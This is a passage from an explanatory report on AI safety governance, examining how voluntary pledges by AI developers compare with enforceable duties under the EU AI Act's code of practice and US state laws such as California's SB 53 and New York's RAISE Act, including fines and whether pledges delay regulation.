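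States can act without the FTC. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If they win, other states will have a model for suing over safety promises made to customers, though it will be less useful for enforcing promises that customers never heard about.

### The EU code: optional to sign, hard to ignore

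The EU's code of practice differs from a purely voluntary pledge because it rests on duties that the AI Act already places on every provider of a general-purpose model, with extra safety duties for the most capable ones. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asked for the signature of someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The Commission said that, for signatories, it would focus its enforcement on monitoring whether they followed the code.

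A signatory that departs from the code loses the easiest way to show that it meets its legal duties and has to find another. Doing so is not in itself illegal, though, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law.

In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) expects companies that don't sign the code to explain from the start how their own measures satisfy the AI Act, for example by comparing them point by point with the code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Meta has not signed any of the code, and xAI has not signed the chapters on transparency and copyright. The code therefore sets a benchmark even for companies that refused it. The Act also lets the Commission take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, so signing could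 reduce a company's fine.

Companies had to meet these duties from August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and punish them only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

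The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

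A company that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, whereas a false answer under the G7 reporting scheme can lead only to delisting. This matters because self-reports are of little use when companies can lie without penalty. The office can also learn of false answers through the channels it has opened for complaints and whistleblowers.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. But the companies' answers may never become public, so customers and rivals may learn less than the regulator does.

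The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the three groups, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Pour Demain is campaigning for stronger enforcement, so it has reason to stress the shortage, but large fines will do little to deter companies if the office lacks the staff to build a case.

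Lawyers have begun to read the code much as they read statutes. The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for risk examined the ordinary meaning of the code's words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also applied the EU principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has practical effect.

### Promises that became statutes

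American states have written some of the companies' own promises into law. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using an amount of computing power that only the largest projects use. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds independent audits from 2028.

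| Earlier promise | What state law requires | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | California and New York: publish one and follow it | Where to set the thresholds |
| Publish a safety report on each significant new model (White House, 2023) | California and New York: publish a report with each new frontier model | Much of the detail |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House, 2023) | California and New York: describe the protection in the framework, then keep to it | How strong the protection is |
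| Share information about risks with governments (White House, 2023) | Report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Whether to report lesser incidents |
| Accept outside audits (Canada's code, 2023; White House Accord, 2026) | Illinois: independent audits from 2028 | Whether to have audits before then |
| Stop if risks exceed the company's own thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | No general duty to stop | Whether the framework contains such a rule |

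California's law also solves two problems that the FTC would face. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the company's framework, whether or not a customer relied on them. And it protects employees who work on these risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, so a company can no longer use a contract like the one OpenAI once used to stop them from doing so.

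The last row of the table shows the limit of this approach. The California law requires a developer to follow its framework but lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful under that rule. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that takes effect in 2027 does not include that ban.

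Vague wording causes disputes under a statute too. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Companies made similar arguments about their voluntary pledges. Under the law, however, the state's attorney general can ask a court to decide who is right, and a company that loses can be fined.

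The state fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier invented example of reputational pressure, a company saved $20 million by skipping its tests and expected to lose $10 million in business. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, the expected loss would rise only to $11 million, and skipping the tests would still be cheaper. If the company had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. A one in fifty chance of that fine would raise the expected loss from $10 million to $22 million, and the company would run the tests.

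The California law could still change companies' conduct in ways the example leaves out. Directors who would tolerate a broken pledge may be less willing to ignore lawyers who tell them they are breaking the law, and business customers often require suppliers to obey it. Campaigners can also explain an admitted violation much more easily than a dispute over what a company meant by a pledge it made at a summit in Seoul.

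### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of pledges can argue that they make later legislation easier. Companies promised safety frameworks in May 2024, most of the largest developers had published one by February 2025, and California made them compulsory for large developers from 2026. By then it was hard to claim that writing one was impossible. The 2023 commitments and the Accord also both allow for legislation to replace them.

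Critics answer that companies make modest promises to avoid stricter rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments to test whether this works on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental regulation. All three became less keen on tougher government rules when they learned that firms had set up fairly modest voluntary programmes. Malhotra explained in Stanford GSB (2019) that firms signal they are dealing with the problem themselves so that onerous regulation looks unnecessary.

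The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. An earlier version by Malhotra and colleagues, from 2017, had found it only when nearly all of them did. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, so by that standard it is poorly placed to calm demands for regulation. Five weeks after the signing, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't refute the experiments, since many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills, and few may have heard of the Accord. The experiments also measured what people wanted, which is several steps removed from a legislature passing a law.

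Delaying a law is not always harmful. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models firms that can regulate themselves while activists threaten boycotts and a government may step in. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. If a voluntary scheme achieves most of what a law would, the public may gain from the saving. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds the condition that firms must make a genuine effort rather than greenwash. For AI, monitoring is the main way to find out whether the effort is genuine, so an unmonitored pledge brings the harms of delay without any assurance of the benefits.

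Pledges may also limit what a later law contains. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53, which passed a year later, mostly required large developers to publish and follow documents that several of them already had. Legislators may have found it easier to require what companies had already accepted. Or perhaps only a transparency law could pass, and the pledges made little difference.

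Congress may soon provide another test. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

#### Who benefits from the rules?

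Some critics suspect that large developers want regulation because they can shape it. Walker reported that Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would stop smaller competitors from catching up. The Accord, which Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted, is consistent with that accusation. Rules based on what the leading companies already do cost them little, while a new competitor has to hire auditors and compliance staff.

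The companies reply that the laws apply mainly to them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, noting that the bill spared smaller companies and put into law practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without a legal minimum, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The revenue threshold supports the companies' reply, because a start-up with $50 million in sales escapes the main duties, however good its model is. Ferguson also has a stake in the argument, since he serves an administration that prefers self-policing to a federal law.

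Neither side's motives settle whether a particular rule is good, but the rules a company supports are some evidence of its motives. Endorsing SB 53 committed Anthropic to little that was new, since it already published most of what the law required. Supporting a law that required every large developer to pause when its safeguards fell short would be much stronger evidence. Such a law would also remove Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, since it would bind rivals too.
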